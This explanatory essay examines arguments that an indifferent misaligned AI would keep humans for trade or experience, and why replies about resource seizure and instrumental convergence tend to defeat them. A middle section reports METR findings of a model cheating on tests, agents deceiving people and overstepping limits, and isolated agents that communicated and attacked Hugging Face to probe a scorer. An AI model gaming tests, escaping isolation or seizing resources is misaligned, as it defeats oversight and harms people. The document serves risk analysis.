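# Arguments that a misaligned AI would keep humans for trade or experience, and why they tend to fail

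## The AI in question and the two arguments for its sparing people

Some people argue that even a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) with no concern for human welfare would keep people alive because they are useful to it. The trade argument is that people can produce things that help the AI towards its goal, so it would keep them as trading partners. The experience argument is that people have learned things from their lives that the AI may not know, and they go on learning, so it would keep them as a source of information.

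### Goals, policies and means

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what people want. Some misaligned AIs would care about people a little, but the two arguments concern an indifferent one, whose goal gives human welfare no weight either way. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argue that powerful systems could threaten human survival without being hostile. AGI means AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. The AI in question is also powerful enough to get rid of people if doing so served its goal, whereas a weaker system might leave people alone simply because it had no choice.

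Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that intelligence and motivation can vary independently, as they do among clever but immoral people, because a search for effective plans can serve any goal. An AI indifferent to people is therefore possible, though readers new to the subject often doubt that anything so intelligent could have a goal so foreign to human concerns. How likely developers are to build one remains open, but the two arguments for its sparing people don't depend on that likelihood, since both concern what such an AI would do if it existed.

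What it would do depends on how it chooses. A policy is a complete plan of action, covering every situation the AI might meet. Since the results of a policy are uncertain, the AI compares policies by their expected goal achievement, that is, by the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

Here π is the policy, o is a possible outcome, P(o | π) is the probability of that outcome if the AI follows the policy, and U(o) measures how far the outcome advances the goal. Suppose one policy yields 100 units for certain, while another has a one in five chance of yielding 1,000 units and otherwise yields nothing. Their expected values are 100 and 200, so the AI chooses the second policy.

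The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems able to improve themselves would tend to choose in this way, whatever their original design. He gave the reasoning in a conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel and ending no better off by its own standards. A theorem of economics shows that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it maximised the expected value of some consistent measure of outcomes. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove the flaws that waste its resources, and the end point of that process is an expected-value maximiser. Although the theorem is well established, it is a prediction that actual AI systems will reach that end point, and Omohundro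 himself says the resulting tendencies appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

Here, saying that an AI "wants" or "prefers" something means only that its actions steer the world towards that thing. The chess program Stockfish, for example, defends its pawns tenaciously without feeling anything.

A thing has final value for an agent if it is part of the agent's goal, and instrumental value if it only helps to bring about something else. Money has instrumental value for most people. For the AI under discussion, people can have only instrumental value, which lasts only as long as they remain a good means to its goal.

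Some means are useful for almost any goal, which is known as instrumental convergence. Omohundro illustrated it with a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it will place a high value on staying on and will resist being switched off. More computing power would let it play better, so it will try to acquire some, including by breaking into other machines. The same reasoning applies to other goals, since space, time, energy and matter help with almost all of them, and an agent that gives no weight to others has no intrinsic reason to avoid hurting them to get these resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a similar list, which also includes better technology and improvements to the system's own thinking, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*.

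Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that the AI need not hate anyone, but human bodies contain atoms that it could use, so leaving people alive has an opportunity cost. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up, and both arguments for sparing people must account for it. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduced Yudkowsky's reasoning and replied to it point by point.

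The usual example of an indifferent AI is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary system that wants only as many paperclips as possible. The example is useful because the goal is plainly free of human values and anyone can tell which of two outcomes contains more paperclips. It is also a significant simplification, because a real system might have many goals, and some might be satiable, meaning that the AI could fully meet them and stop. The paperclip goal is open-ended, so more resources always advance it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky defends the simplification by supposing that training produces a goal with a hundred odd components. He reasons that at least one of them is probably open-ended, and that one is enough to make every further bit of energy worth having. His argument rests on plausibility, without an estimate of the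 odds, and a reader who expects AI systems to have modest, satiable goals will find the paperclip maximiser a poor guide.

### The arguments premise by premise

Instrumental convergence implies that almost any goal makes resources worth acquiring, so one might hope that almost any goal also makes people worth keeping. The trade argument makes this case in economic terms, and its strongest version is as follows.

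1. The AI's goal calls for goods or services, and its capacity to produce them is finite, so whatever it spends on one task it cannot spend on another.
2. People can produce some of these goods or services at a lower opportunity cost than the AI can, even if the AI makes everything with less effort.
3. Where opportunity costs differ, some rate of exchange leaves both sides with more than they would have by working alone.
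4. Trade with people requires living people who have the means to work.
5. No other use of people, or of the land, energy and matter that sustain them, would advance the goal further than trading with them does.
6. The AI follows the policy with the highest expected goal achievement.

It follows that the AI keeps people alive as trading partners. Premise 2 describes comparative advantage, and premise 3 is the lesson that the economist David Ricardo drew from it. These premises explain much of the argument's appeal because they hold even for a partner who is worse at everything. Popular versions tend to leave out premise 5, but the conclusion does not follow without it, because the AI could benefit from one policy but benefit more from another.

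The experience argument has a parallel structure, with information in the place of goods.

1. The AI is uncertain about facts that bear on its goal.
2. Billions of people have led varied lives, and their memories, skills and habits of thought contain observations that the AI lacks, many of which nobody has written down.
3. People who stay alive go on having new experiences, which no archive made today could contain.
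4. Some of this experience might lead the AI to a better plan, and an agent free to ignore what it learns can expect to do at least as well with free information as without it.
5. Keeping people alive gives the AI more of this benefit, net of all costs, than any other way of using the same resources.
6. The AI follows the policy with the highest expected goal achievement.

In the second argument, the AI keeps people alive for what they know and may come to know. In one version, people are advisers who occasionally make good suggestions. In another, they are objects of study. A participant in an early online discussion claimed that even an AI built to maximise the number of gold atoms would want to preserve humans, because the history of one intelligent species holds clues about aliens the AI might one day meet. The AI would have to let advisers speak freely and pursue their own interests,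 but it could study people while allowing them much less freedom.

The argument is about living people mainly because of premise 3. If the AI wanted only what people already know, it could in principle copy that knowledge once and have no further use for them. Premise 5 is again the contested one, and it is stronger than the claim that human experience is valuable, or even inexhaustible.

A sparing policy (π1) keeps people alive because they are useful to the AI's goal. A harsher policy (π2) achieves more of the same goal without keeping them alive. The standard reply to both arguments is that the AI can find such a π2 for nearly any π1, for instance by replacing people with better producers.

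### Who has made and answered them

People first appealed to Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage to calm fears about employment. J. Hughes (2008), writing about a conference on the future of AI, quoted Patri Friedman's comment that comparative advantage trivially refuted a speaker's claims. Hughes replied that the machines under discussion were supposed to surpass people as people surpass ants, and he doubted that people would find anything to sell them.

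Two years later, the argument came up in a dispute about human survival. In October 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an essay against what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably leave no place for humans. He accepted that the conclusion followed from its premises but rejected the premises. When readers discussed the essay on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk was a major topic, one suggested that an AI better than people at every task would still gain by trading with them, because it could not do everything itself. Another replied that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but converting them into something more efficient might be better still.

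The experience argument appears in fewer sources than the trade argument. *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a LessWrong post that collected material for a review of the field, asked readers for examples of the claim that AIs will always need something humans have. The post reported plenty of sources for the trade argument but hardly any for this claim, and kept the two separate. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey later answered briefly that the trade argument assumes the AI lacks the will or opportunity to eliminate people and trade with a better partner of its own making. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an undated page from an online encyclopedia of AI safety, discusses both arguments and gives them a single reply. It adds that people tend to treat an imagined paperclip maximiser as a boss to win over, so they look for reasons why the outcome they want would also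 suit the boss, whereas the AI is looking only for paperclips.

The debate revived in September 2024, when Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would leave Earth its sunlight because the solar system has so many other resources. Part of his essay dealt with trade, and within days *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discussed his remarks on Ricardo. Thompson (2025) has since defended the economic case more carefully. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* uses a simple model to argue that an acquisitive superintelligence would stop short of full predation under surprisingly weak conditions. Thompson assumes an AI as selfish as Yudkowsky's, but the two disagree about what would best serve its interests, so their dispute is over premise 5.

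### What would count as sparing people

The claim that humanity would survive a misaligned AI can mean at least three things: that some people survive, that nearly all of them do, or that people remain as well off as they were before the AI. Participants in this debate often treat these as a single outcome, though an argument can succeed for the weakest claim and fail for the others.

If the trade argument is right, it protects people whose work is worth more to the AI than the resources they use. It protects infants, the very old and the seriously ill only indirectly, if workers can make their families' safety a condition of working. The experience argument supports keeping only a sample of people. If the AI has already studied a million lives, the next one will usually teach it less than the first did, and at some point keeping another person will use resources worth more to the AI than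 what it is likely to learn. So even a sound version of this argument might save only thousands or millions of people out of billions.

Being useful to an AI would not guarantee people a good life. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a sufficiently clever AI could lead people through a series of trades that respected their property rights at every step and still left them with almost nothing. An AI that values people as historical relics would need to preserve even less. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, allows that an AI might keep digital records of people or occasionally run emulations of them. The most plausible way it gives for humanity to go on living is for distant aliens to buy a copy of the record and run the people in it for their own purposes. Whether those copies would be survivors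 is a philosophical question, but a record that nobody runs clearly doesn't meet even the weakest version of the claim that an AI would spare people.

Economists and commentators also invoke comparative advantage in a separate dispute over whether people will still earn a decent living once AI can do most work. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people and AIs are far from perfect substitutes, so humans are unlikely to share the fate of horses after the engine arrived, but it concedes that comparative advantage alone does not guarantee enough to eat. *On comparative advantage and AGI* stresses that no economic law sets the number of jobs or keeps their pay above subsistence. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. *Why I'm Worried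 About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, from February 2026, argues that employment could hold up while pay and bargaining power decline.

All of these writers are discussing a world where human law still holds. A worker there whose wage falls below the cost of food can live on savings, family or public support, so a collapse in wages would not show that people are about to die. The law also prevents employers from seizing a worker's land or body because they have found a better use for them. An indifferent AI beyond the reach of law faces no such restriction, so healthy wages under human law would be weak evidence that it would let people live.

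## The general reply: another policy serves the same goal better

An AI beyond the reach of human law could choose any policy it had the power to carry out. Arbital gives the general reply to the trade and experience arguments as a schema: for any proposed policy π1 that spares humans, there will generally be a harsher policy π2 that yields more paperclips, and a paperclip maximiser will keep looking until it finds one. For the trade argument, π2 is to take people apart for their atoms and build machines designed to make paperclips. For the experience argument, π2 is to copy the contents of every human brain into an archive, then simulate a far greater variety of agents and circumstances to learn as much as possible about making paperclips.

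The schema relies on an elementary property of maximisation. Let Π be the set of policies the AI could carry out, and let H be the part of Π in which people stay alive. Then

max EU(π) over H ≤ max EU(π) over Π

because every policy in H also belongs to Π. The two sides are equal only if one of the very best policies happens to keep people alive. The inequality leaves open whether that is so. The word "generally" in the schema therefore makes an empirical claim, that people are seldom the best use an AI could find for the resources they live on. Anyone who defends π1 has to dispute that claim, and it is no answer to show that π1 would yield a great many paperclips.

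### What keeping people has to beat

Gains from trade are gains over working alone, which for the AI would mean leaving people their land and energy and getting nothing from them. The trade argument therefore shows at most that the AI does better by trading with people than by ignoring them. The experience argument has the same limit, because it compares an AI that can consult people with one that can't. But a powerful AI could also take what people own without giving anything in return, or replace them, using the land, energy and matter that sustain them for machines that serve its goal.

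To compare keeping with replacing, measure everything in paperclips. Let V be what people's goods, services and information add to the AI's total, and D the cost of dealing with them, which includes bargaining, checking their work and guarding against trouble. Let A be what the resources that sustain people would yield in their best other use, and C the cost of conversion, which includes removing the people and building whatever takes their place. Keeping people brings in V − D, replacing them brings in A − C, and the AI keeps them only if

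V − D ≥ A − C

If the trade argument succeeds, it shows that the value of trading with people minus its costs (V − D) is greater than zero, which is what the AI would get by ignoring them. But the AI could also take people's property, and the argument doesn't establish what that would yield after costs (A − C). Keeping people as partners would have to yield more than that as well.

The comparison depends on the time span, because V, D and A recur every year while most of C is incurred once. Suppose, for illustration, that people add 100 units a year and dealing with them uses up 10, that their resources would otherwise yield 1,000 a year, and that conversion uses up 9,500. After ten years, keeping people has yielded a net 900 units and replacing them only 500. After twenty years, the totals are 1,800 and 10,500. Replacement becomes the better option after C ÷ (A − V + D) years, or about ten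 and a half. A large C could therefore protect people from an AI that plans for a few years or gives little weight to later results. It gives much less protection against one that plans for centuries, unless people are worth at least as much each year as whatever would replace them.

### Why most goals favour resources and few favour kindness

The argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources does not extend to kindness. An AI with more energy can still do everything it could do before, since it can leave the surplus unused, and it can also do some new things. More resources therefore never lower the best result it can achieve, and for most goals they raise it. A rule of keeping people alive removes options. If the goal doesn't concern people, removing options can't by itself raise the best achievable result, and it lowers that result whenever the rule excludes the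 best policy.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith develops the first half of this contrast in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which argues that power helps with achieving objectives almost by definition and can be thought of as the number of options an agent has. His example comes from the AI developer OpenAI, which trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to control the objects. The hiders blocked the way into their room, the seekers used a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp before the seekers could use it. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that the trainers weren't trying to discourage such behaviour. The experiment shows how a reward for one thing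 can teach an agent to control another, but it doesn't show how far a more capable system would go.

Many people show little interest in power, even though it would serve their goals. Carlsmith replies that this is due in good part to their circumstances. Most people are about as capable as their neighbours, live under laws and social pressure, and have moral scruples about many ways of getting ahead. Few of them devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The same circumstances explain why kindness is so often useful among people, since a reputation for decency helps when others are strong enough to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. An AI much stronger than everyone else would have less use for such a reputation.

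### A model of an agent that takes what it can use

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model of this reasoning. The model divides a universe into a finite number of regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, an agent chooses an action in each region. Actions may use up or produce resources, and the agent can move resources between regions. Resources include technology as well as matter and energy, since a machine can make new actions possible. The agent scores each region separately by its final state and follows the strategy with the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if that region gets the same score whatever its final state.

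Suppose people live in a region h, and the agent is indifferent to what happens there. Suppose it can do something in h that eventually returns all the resources it used and yields a surplus, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than was used to make it. "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls this a "cheap lunch". Its central theorem is that if a cheap lunch exists, and the surplus would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, then every optimal strategy includes some action that draws new resources from h. A strategy that draws nothing from h can at most achieve the best result available elsewhere without outside help, plus the fixed score for h. A strategy that uses the surplus achieves more elsewhere and gets the same score for h. A further theorem extends the result to an agent that cares about h a little, provided that the gain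 elsewhere exceeds the largest difference that events in h could make to its score.

The Bit Universe is a toy example of this result. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants 1s in the regions it cares about. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and changing a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. Suppose h contains four bits and the only other region, which the agent cares about, contains four 0s. If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and it finishes with two 1s. If it burns all four bits in h, it can change all four of its own bits to 1s. People in h may have arranged their bits in a pattern they value, but the pattern doesn't affect how much energy the agent gets.

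An agent that bought materials from people would satisfy the theorem, because trade also draws resources out of h. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent would kill anyone. That conclusion also requires comparing keeping people with replacing them, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares do. In their model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more than force or other means would. They accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but they expect this to change if it gains a decisive advantage.

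To show that the Earth holds enough to be worth stripping, the paper cites estimates that each square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, on the order of 100 million joules of chemical energy in living and dead matter. Richer supplies elsewhere would not protect people, since an agent could collect those and the Earth's too. It would have a reason to stop only if stripping the Earth used up more than it yielded, which the paper finds hard to believe given how readily people already draw a surplus from the biosphere. However, these figures are for gross energy. They correspond to A before C is subtracted, and they leave out what people might produce if the AI kept them.

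The paper also acknowledges limits to its model. The agent has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it acts on. The model can handle other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict how they will respond. This last simplification matters a good deal here because people, unlike bits in a row, can bargain, hide things and fight back.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that theorems like these establish much less than people fear. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

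- *Goal realisation:* certain things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is harder to prove than the one before it. More money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals doesn't have to sacrifice all the others for the one that power would serve.

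The agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe then seems to him a wise fool, clever enough to overpower humanity but with preferences as crude as a count of bits. The weight it gives each region is set outside the model, presumably by its designers, who could give the human region a large weight. They might also tell an AI to estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally acceptable, and to ignore actions below some threshold. Since there is good evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, he thinks one can't assume that a more capable AI would lack moral understanding or the motivation to act on it.

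Thorstad also criticises a later theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about the number of options an agent keeps open. Roughly, if one action leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, then most ways of assigning rewards to those futures favour the first action. Being switched off leads to only one future, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad imagines designers replacing the off state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent could enter but never leave. By the same method of counting, most reward assignments would now favour entering. A sensible agent would surely notice that these states are much alike, but then counting them no longer predicts what it will do. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the AI fewer agents to interact with. For an AI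 that values its options, this would be a reason to keep people and would add to V. How much it would add depends on how far those interactions would serve the AI's goal.

Thorstad makes a good case against using such theorems to predict what AI systems in general will do. We can't use the model to estimate how many systems would be indifferent to people, because indifference is one of its assumptions. But the trade and experience arguments concern an AI that is already indifferent, and Thorstad doesn't disagree with Benson-Tilsen and Soares about such an AI. He calls it plausible, and not especially novel, that an agent without concern for people would treat them badly, and he compares its attitude to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every morning.

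### The four premises of the reply

The general reply therefore depends on assumptions about the AI and its situation, which one can state separately:

1. The AI's goal is open-ended.
2. The resources that sustain people have rival uses, so the AI can't fully use them for its own purposes and leave them to people as well.
3. A harsher policy is available to the AI and safe for it.
4. The AI searches widely among possible policies and acts on what it finds.

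It is hard to deny that resources have rival uses, since sunlight that falls on a solar panel can't also ripen wheat. It is less certain that the AI's goal would be open-ended, and an AI with a satiable goal might fully achieve it before it needed anyone's fields. People can also dispute how safe the harsher policy would be and how widely the AI would search for alternatives, though the breadth of its search can be tested to some extent.

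### Could the harsher policy be unsafe for the AI?

People might make the harsher policy dangerous for an AI by fighting back. The economist Joshua Gans gives another reason an AI might avoid it in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where he argues that a paperclip maximiser might choose to remain weak because the means of becoming strong would threaten its own goal.

He starts from a "jungle economy", a model devised by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which the strong take from the weak and nobody has to trade. People differ in strength s, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and those of strength s hold resources f(s). An AI that reaches strength y can take everything from everyone weaker than itself, but reaching that strength costs c(y). It therefore chooses y to maximise

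∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI keeps growing stronger as long as the next-strongest person's resources exceed the extra cost of overpowering them, that is, while f(y) > c′(y). If this holds at every level of strength, the AI becomes stronger than everyone and takes everything. Suppose that resources are spread evenly, with f(s) = 1. If c(y) = y²/4, the extra cost never rises above one half, so the AI takes everything. If c(y) = y², the AI stops at y = ½, and the stronger half of humanity keeps what it has. So far this is the usual argument with the cost of gaining power added.

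Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and to become more powerful it needs one that specialises in power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the AI that made it. Since it would want power and not paperclips, it would take its maker's resources for its own use. The paperclip maximiser would face the same control problem that people face when they build an AI stronger than themselves. It would foresee ending up with no paperclips and leave the specialist switched off. It could still build research AIs, since these would be too weak to take anything from it. Gans concludes that such an AI could get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence could not make people worse off.

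Gans acknowledges that his argument depends on the assumption that self-improvement means creating a separate agent with a different goal. If an AI could learn and grow while staying committed to its original goal, it would face no such rival and would lose this reason for restraint. He leaves open whether that is possible. He considers whether the maker could program the specialist to hand over whatever it seized, and answers that the specialist, never certain that its job was done, would have a reason to keep its power. That answer is less convincing for a copy of the paperclip maximiser, or a successor that also wants paperclips for their own sake. By Gans's own definition, a control problem requires a difference of interests, and a faithful copy would have the same interests as the original. People might also give an AI power directly, for example by putting it in charge of factories,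 and then it would not need a specialist to get started. His model does show that an AI could have a selfish reason for restraint even if people were unable to resist it. Whether a real AI would have that reason depends on how reliably it could pass on its goal.

### Do AI systems search widely and act on what they find?

The assumption that an AI searches widely for plans can fail even if the AI plans well. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, through some flaw in its objectives, schemes to send all the electricity to one of them. It might do this without considering plans to gain more power for itself. Training could have this effect, since developers would presumably penalise any power-seeking they could see. Carlsmith thinks this is possible and would welcome it, but he finds it delicate because the system would have to understand the world well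 enough to see that gaining power for itself would help, yet consistently leave that fact out of its plans.

Present systems give some evidence about how widely AI searches for policies. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted a model as cheating if it exploited faults in the test or used methods that the task forbade. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the model's success rate drops to one half. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR regarded neither figure as a robust measure of the model's ability. The model found policies that scored better than the kind the testers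 had in mind, which is the relation between π1 and π2 on a small scale. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions may also affect how often a model cheats.

In July 2026, during a security evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traced the attack to the agents' efforts to get a passing score. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the overall course of events. Still, the agents went well outside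 their assigned task, and what they found there changed their behavior.

The same evidence gives much less support to the premise that the AI has an open-ended goal. An agent that wants a passing score is finished once it gets one, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have every reason to consider what it could do after the test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits on hard tasks, in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

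Perhaps a capable maximiser would conceal such plans. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that systematic power-seeking would also have come to light. It warned that a later model with a much cleaner record might be more worrying, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions. For now, the evidence most naturally suggests that current agents can search very widely for ways to meet a target someone has set them, but show little sign of seeking more once they have met it. Such an AI could be dangerous in other ways, but it would not be the maximiser that the general reply assumes.

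### Searching is different from being persuaded

Even readers who accept all four premises may feel there must be some good reason for the AI to keep people. Arbital attributes this feeling to the habit of treating the AI as a boss to win over, and notes that the habit persists after a refusal. Suppose an employee argues that a raise would be good for the company, and the boss answers that new computers would be better. The employee immediately starts finding fault with computers. Likewise, someone who hears of π2 starts looking for hidden drawbacks in replacing people. Arbital links this to the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers's observation that deceiving others often begins with deceiving oneself. An advocate who sincerely believes a convenient argument will usually make it more convincingly. An imaginary AI also never rejects the argument, so nothing forces the person making it to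 give it up.

One remedy is to replace the mind in the example with a time machine that always emits whichever electromagnetic pulses lead to the most paperclips in the future. Nobody can reason with it or appeal to its interests, and which pulses it will emit is a question of fact. This separates the question of what would produce the most paperclips from the question of what would make an attractive offer. It doesn't answer the first question, since the machine would preserve people if that led to the most paperclips. The machine also never overlooks a possibility, so the example illustrates the premise of a wide search but gives no reason to believe that a real AI would satisfy it.

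Arbital also suggests estimating how many paperclips an AI could make by converting every galaxy within reach, and then asking how sparing people could yield more. The exercise slightly overstates what the AI would lose by sparing people, because it could keep them on Earth and convert nearly everything else. The loss would be a tiny fraction of the total. An AI with an open-ended goal would still avoid that loss unless it got something of equal value from people.

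As for self-deception, having a motive to believe something is not evidence that it is false. People who hope to survive have a motive to overrate their usefulness, and people who have predicted disaster for years may have a motive to underrate it. Neither motive affects the values of V, D, A and C.

Biologists had to learn a similar discipline about natural selection. Many used to expect animals to limit their own breeding for the good of the group, so as not to exhaust the food supply. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards became the best-known advocate of this view. But an animal that holds back leaves fewer young than a neighbour that doesn't, so restraint tends to die out within a group even if the whole group would be better off with it. Selection between groups could preserve restraint only if it outweighed this loss.

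The biologist Michael Wade applied strong selection between groups of flour beetles in the laboratory. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a later paper that summarises his experiment, describes how he favoured large groups in one set of beetles and small groups in another. After nine rounds of selection, the groups averaged 178 beetles in the first set and 20 in the second, so selection between groups can clearly have a large effect when an experimenter imposes it. According to a popular retelling, the small groups stayed small because the beetles ate one another's eggs and larvae, rather than restraining their breeding as Wynne-Edwards's followers would have hoped. The averages don't show whether this is right, since Wade selected only on the number of beetles, and a group may be small because its members lay few eggs or because they eat many.

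## What comparative advantage proves and what it assumes

The trade argument rests mainly on the theorem of comparative advantage. The theorem is sound, but it proves less than people who cite it against AI risk often suppose, and it depends on conditions that a much stronger AI could break.

### Cloth and wine

The standard example comes from Ricardo's *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes one unit of each good for itself, England uses the labour of 220 men and Portugal that of 170. If England instead makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two of wine, and they trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, each country consumes the same as before, but England uses the labour of 200 men and Portugal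 that of 160.

| Men's labour for one year | One unit of cloth | One unit of wine | Both goods, working alone | Two units of its speciality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 220 | 200 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 170 | 160 |

These savings are possible because the two countries have different opportunity costs. The men who make a unit of cloth in England could have made 100/120, or five sixths, of a unit of wine. The men who make one in Portugal could have made 90/80, or nine eighths. If a unit of cloth trades for an amount of wine between those two, England gains by selling cloth and Portugal gains by buying it. If the opportunity costs were equal, no price would benefit both countries, however much better one was at making both goods.

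Each party can do at least as well by trading as by living alone, because anyone who is free to trade is also free not to. The option to trade can therefore only add to the results a party can reach. The general reply to the trade argument extends this reasoning to an AI that can also take people's property or replace them.

The theorem doesn't determine how the parties divide the gains. If England sells each unit of cloth for barely more than five sixths of a unit of wine, nearly all the benefit goes to Portugal. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, comparative advantage shows who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone gets paid.

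### Hamburgers and cat videos

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* where the stronger party gains from trade but would gain far more from theft. A person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. With the energy needed for one video, the person could make one hamburger and the AI could make four, so both gain if the person trades a video for two of the AI's hamburgers. The person then gets two hamburgers using 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video using 10 joules instead of 20.

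The trade saves the AI 10 joules. But the person used 10,000 joules to make that one video, and the AI could have made 500 with the same energy. Taking the energy is worth a thousand times as much to the AI as the trade. If the AI gave one hamburger for the video, the least the person would accept, it would still save only 15 joules.

An attempt to take the energy might fail, so Armstrong also considers what odds the AI would accept. If the person can make a hundred videos a day and the universe lasts only for that day, he says the AI would make the attempt even with one chance in 50,000 of success. Success would bring it 50,000 videos, so its expected gain at those odds is one video. This calculation leaves out what the AI loses if a failed attempt ends the trade. A hundred trades save it 1,000 joules and a successful seizure brings in 1,000,000, so it needs a better chance than one in 1,000.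 Armstrong adds that a longer history would make the AI accept even worse odds. That doesn't follow if people would never trade with it again after a failure, because each extra day then increases the gains from trade and from seizure in the same proportion. The correction makes little difference to his conclusion, though, since with a one per cent chance of success the AI would still gain ten times as much on average by trying to take the energy as by trading.

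Armstrong gives several reasons why powerful countries don't simply conquer weak ones, even though the same arithmetic might seem to favour it. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by such a margin. Much of what an invader could gain lies in the other country's people and infrastructure, which take time and effort to rebuild and bring under control. Wars also damage the winner, and governments avoid risk, seldom plan far ahead and need their own citizens' support. Most of these restraints would be weaker for an AI that could build its own workers and had no public to persuade. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people if they already have guarantees against seizure, but that it doesn't provide those guarantees.

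### What the theorem takes for granted

Armstrong's AI has an option that Ricardo's countries lack. The theorem's conclusion, applied to people and an AI, depends on at least five assumptions:

1. Each party can choose to be left alone.
2. Each party owns itself and its resources, and nobody can take them.
3. People go on supplying labour whatever it earns.
4. Neither party can turn the other, or the other's resources, into more of itself.
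5. Dealing with the other party costs little.

Under the theorem, a party's only protection is the freedom to refuse a bad price and be left alone. An AI that could overpower people could also deny them that freedom and take their resources whether or not they agreed to trade.

Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011), in *Trade in the Shadow of Power*, observe that trade theory since Ricardo has usually assumed perfect property rights that cost nothing to enforce, although no authority exists to enforce them between states. In one of their models, England makes cloth and Spain makes wine, and each can divert resources into weapons and seize some of the other's output. If all output is safe, neither country arms, and each one's share of the total benefit depends on how much consumers value its product. If no output is safe, the shares depend on weapons alone, and the country with the more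 valuable product arms less because it gives up more by moving resources into weapons.

Suppose the two countries have equal resources, each one's share of the goods equals its share of the weapons, and consumers value cloth four times as highly as wine. Solving the model gives England 80 per cent of the benefit with perfect security and about 39 per cent with none. Being useful can therefore leave a party weaker if it has to defend itself. Both countries can arm, so the model doesn't describe people facing an AI they can't resist, but it counts against the idea that being useful keeps people safe.

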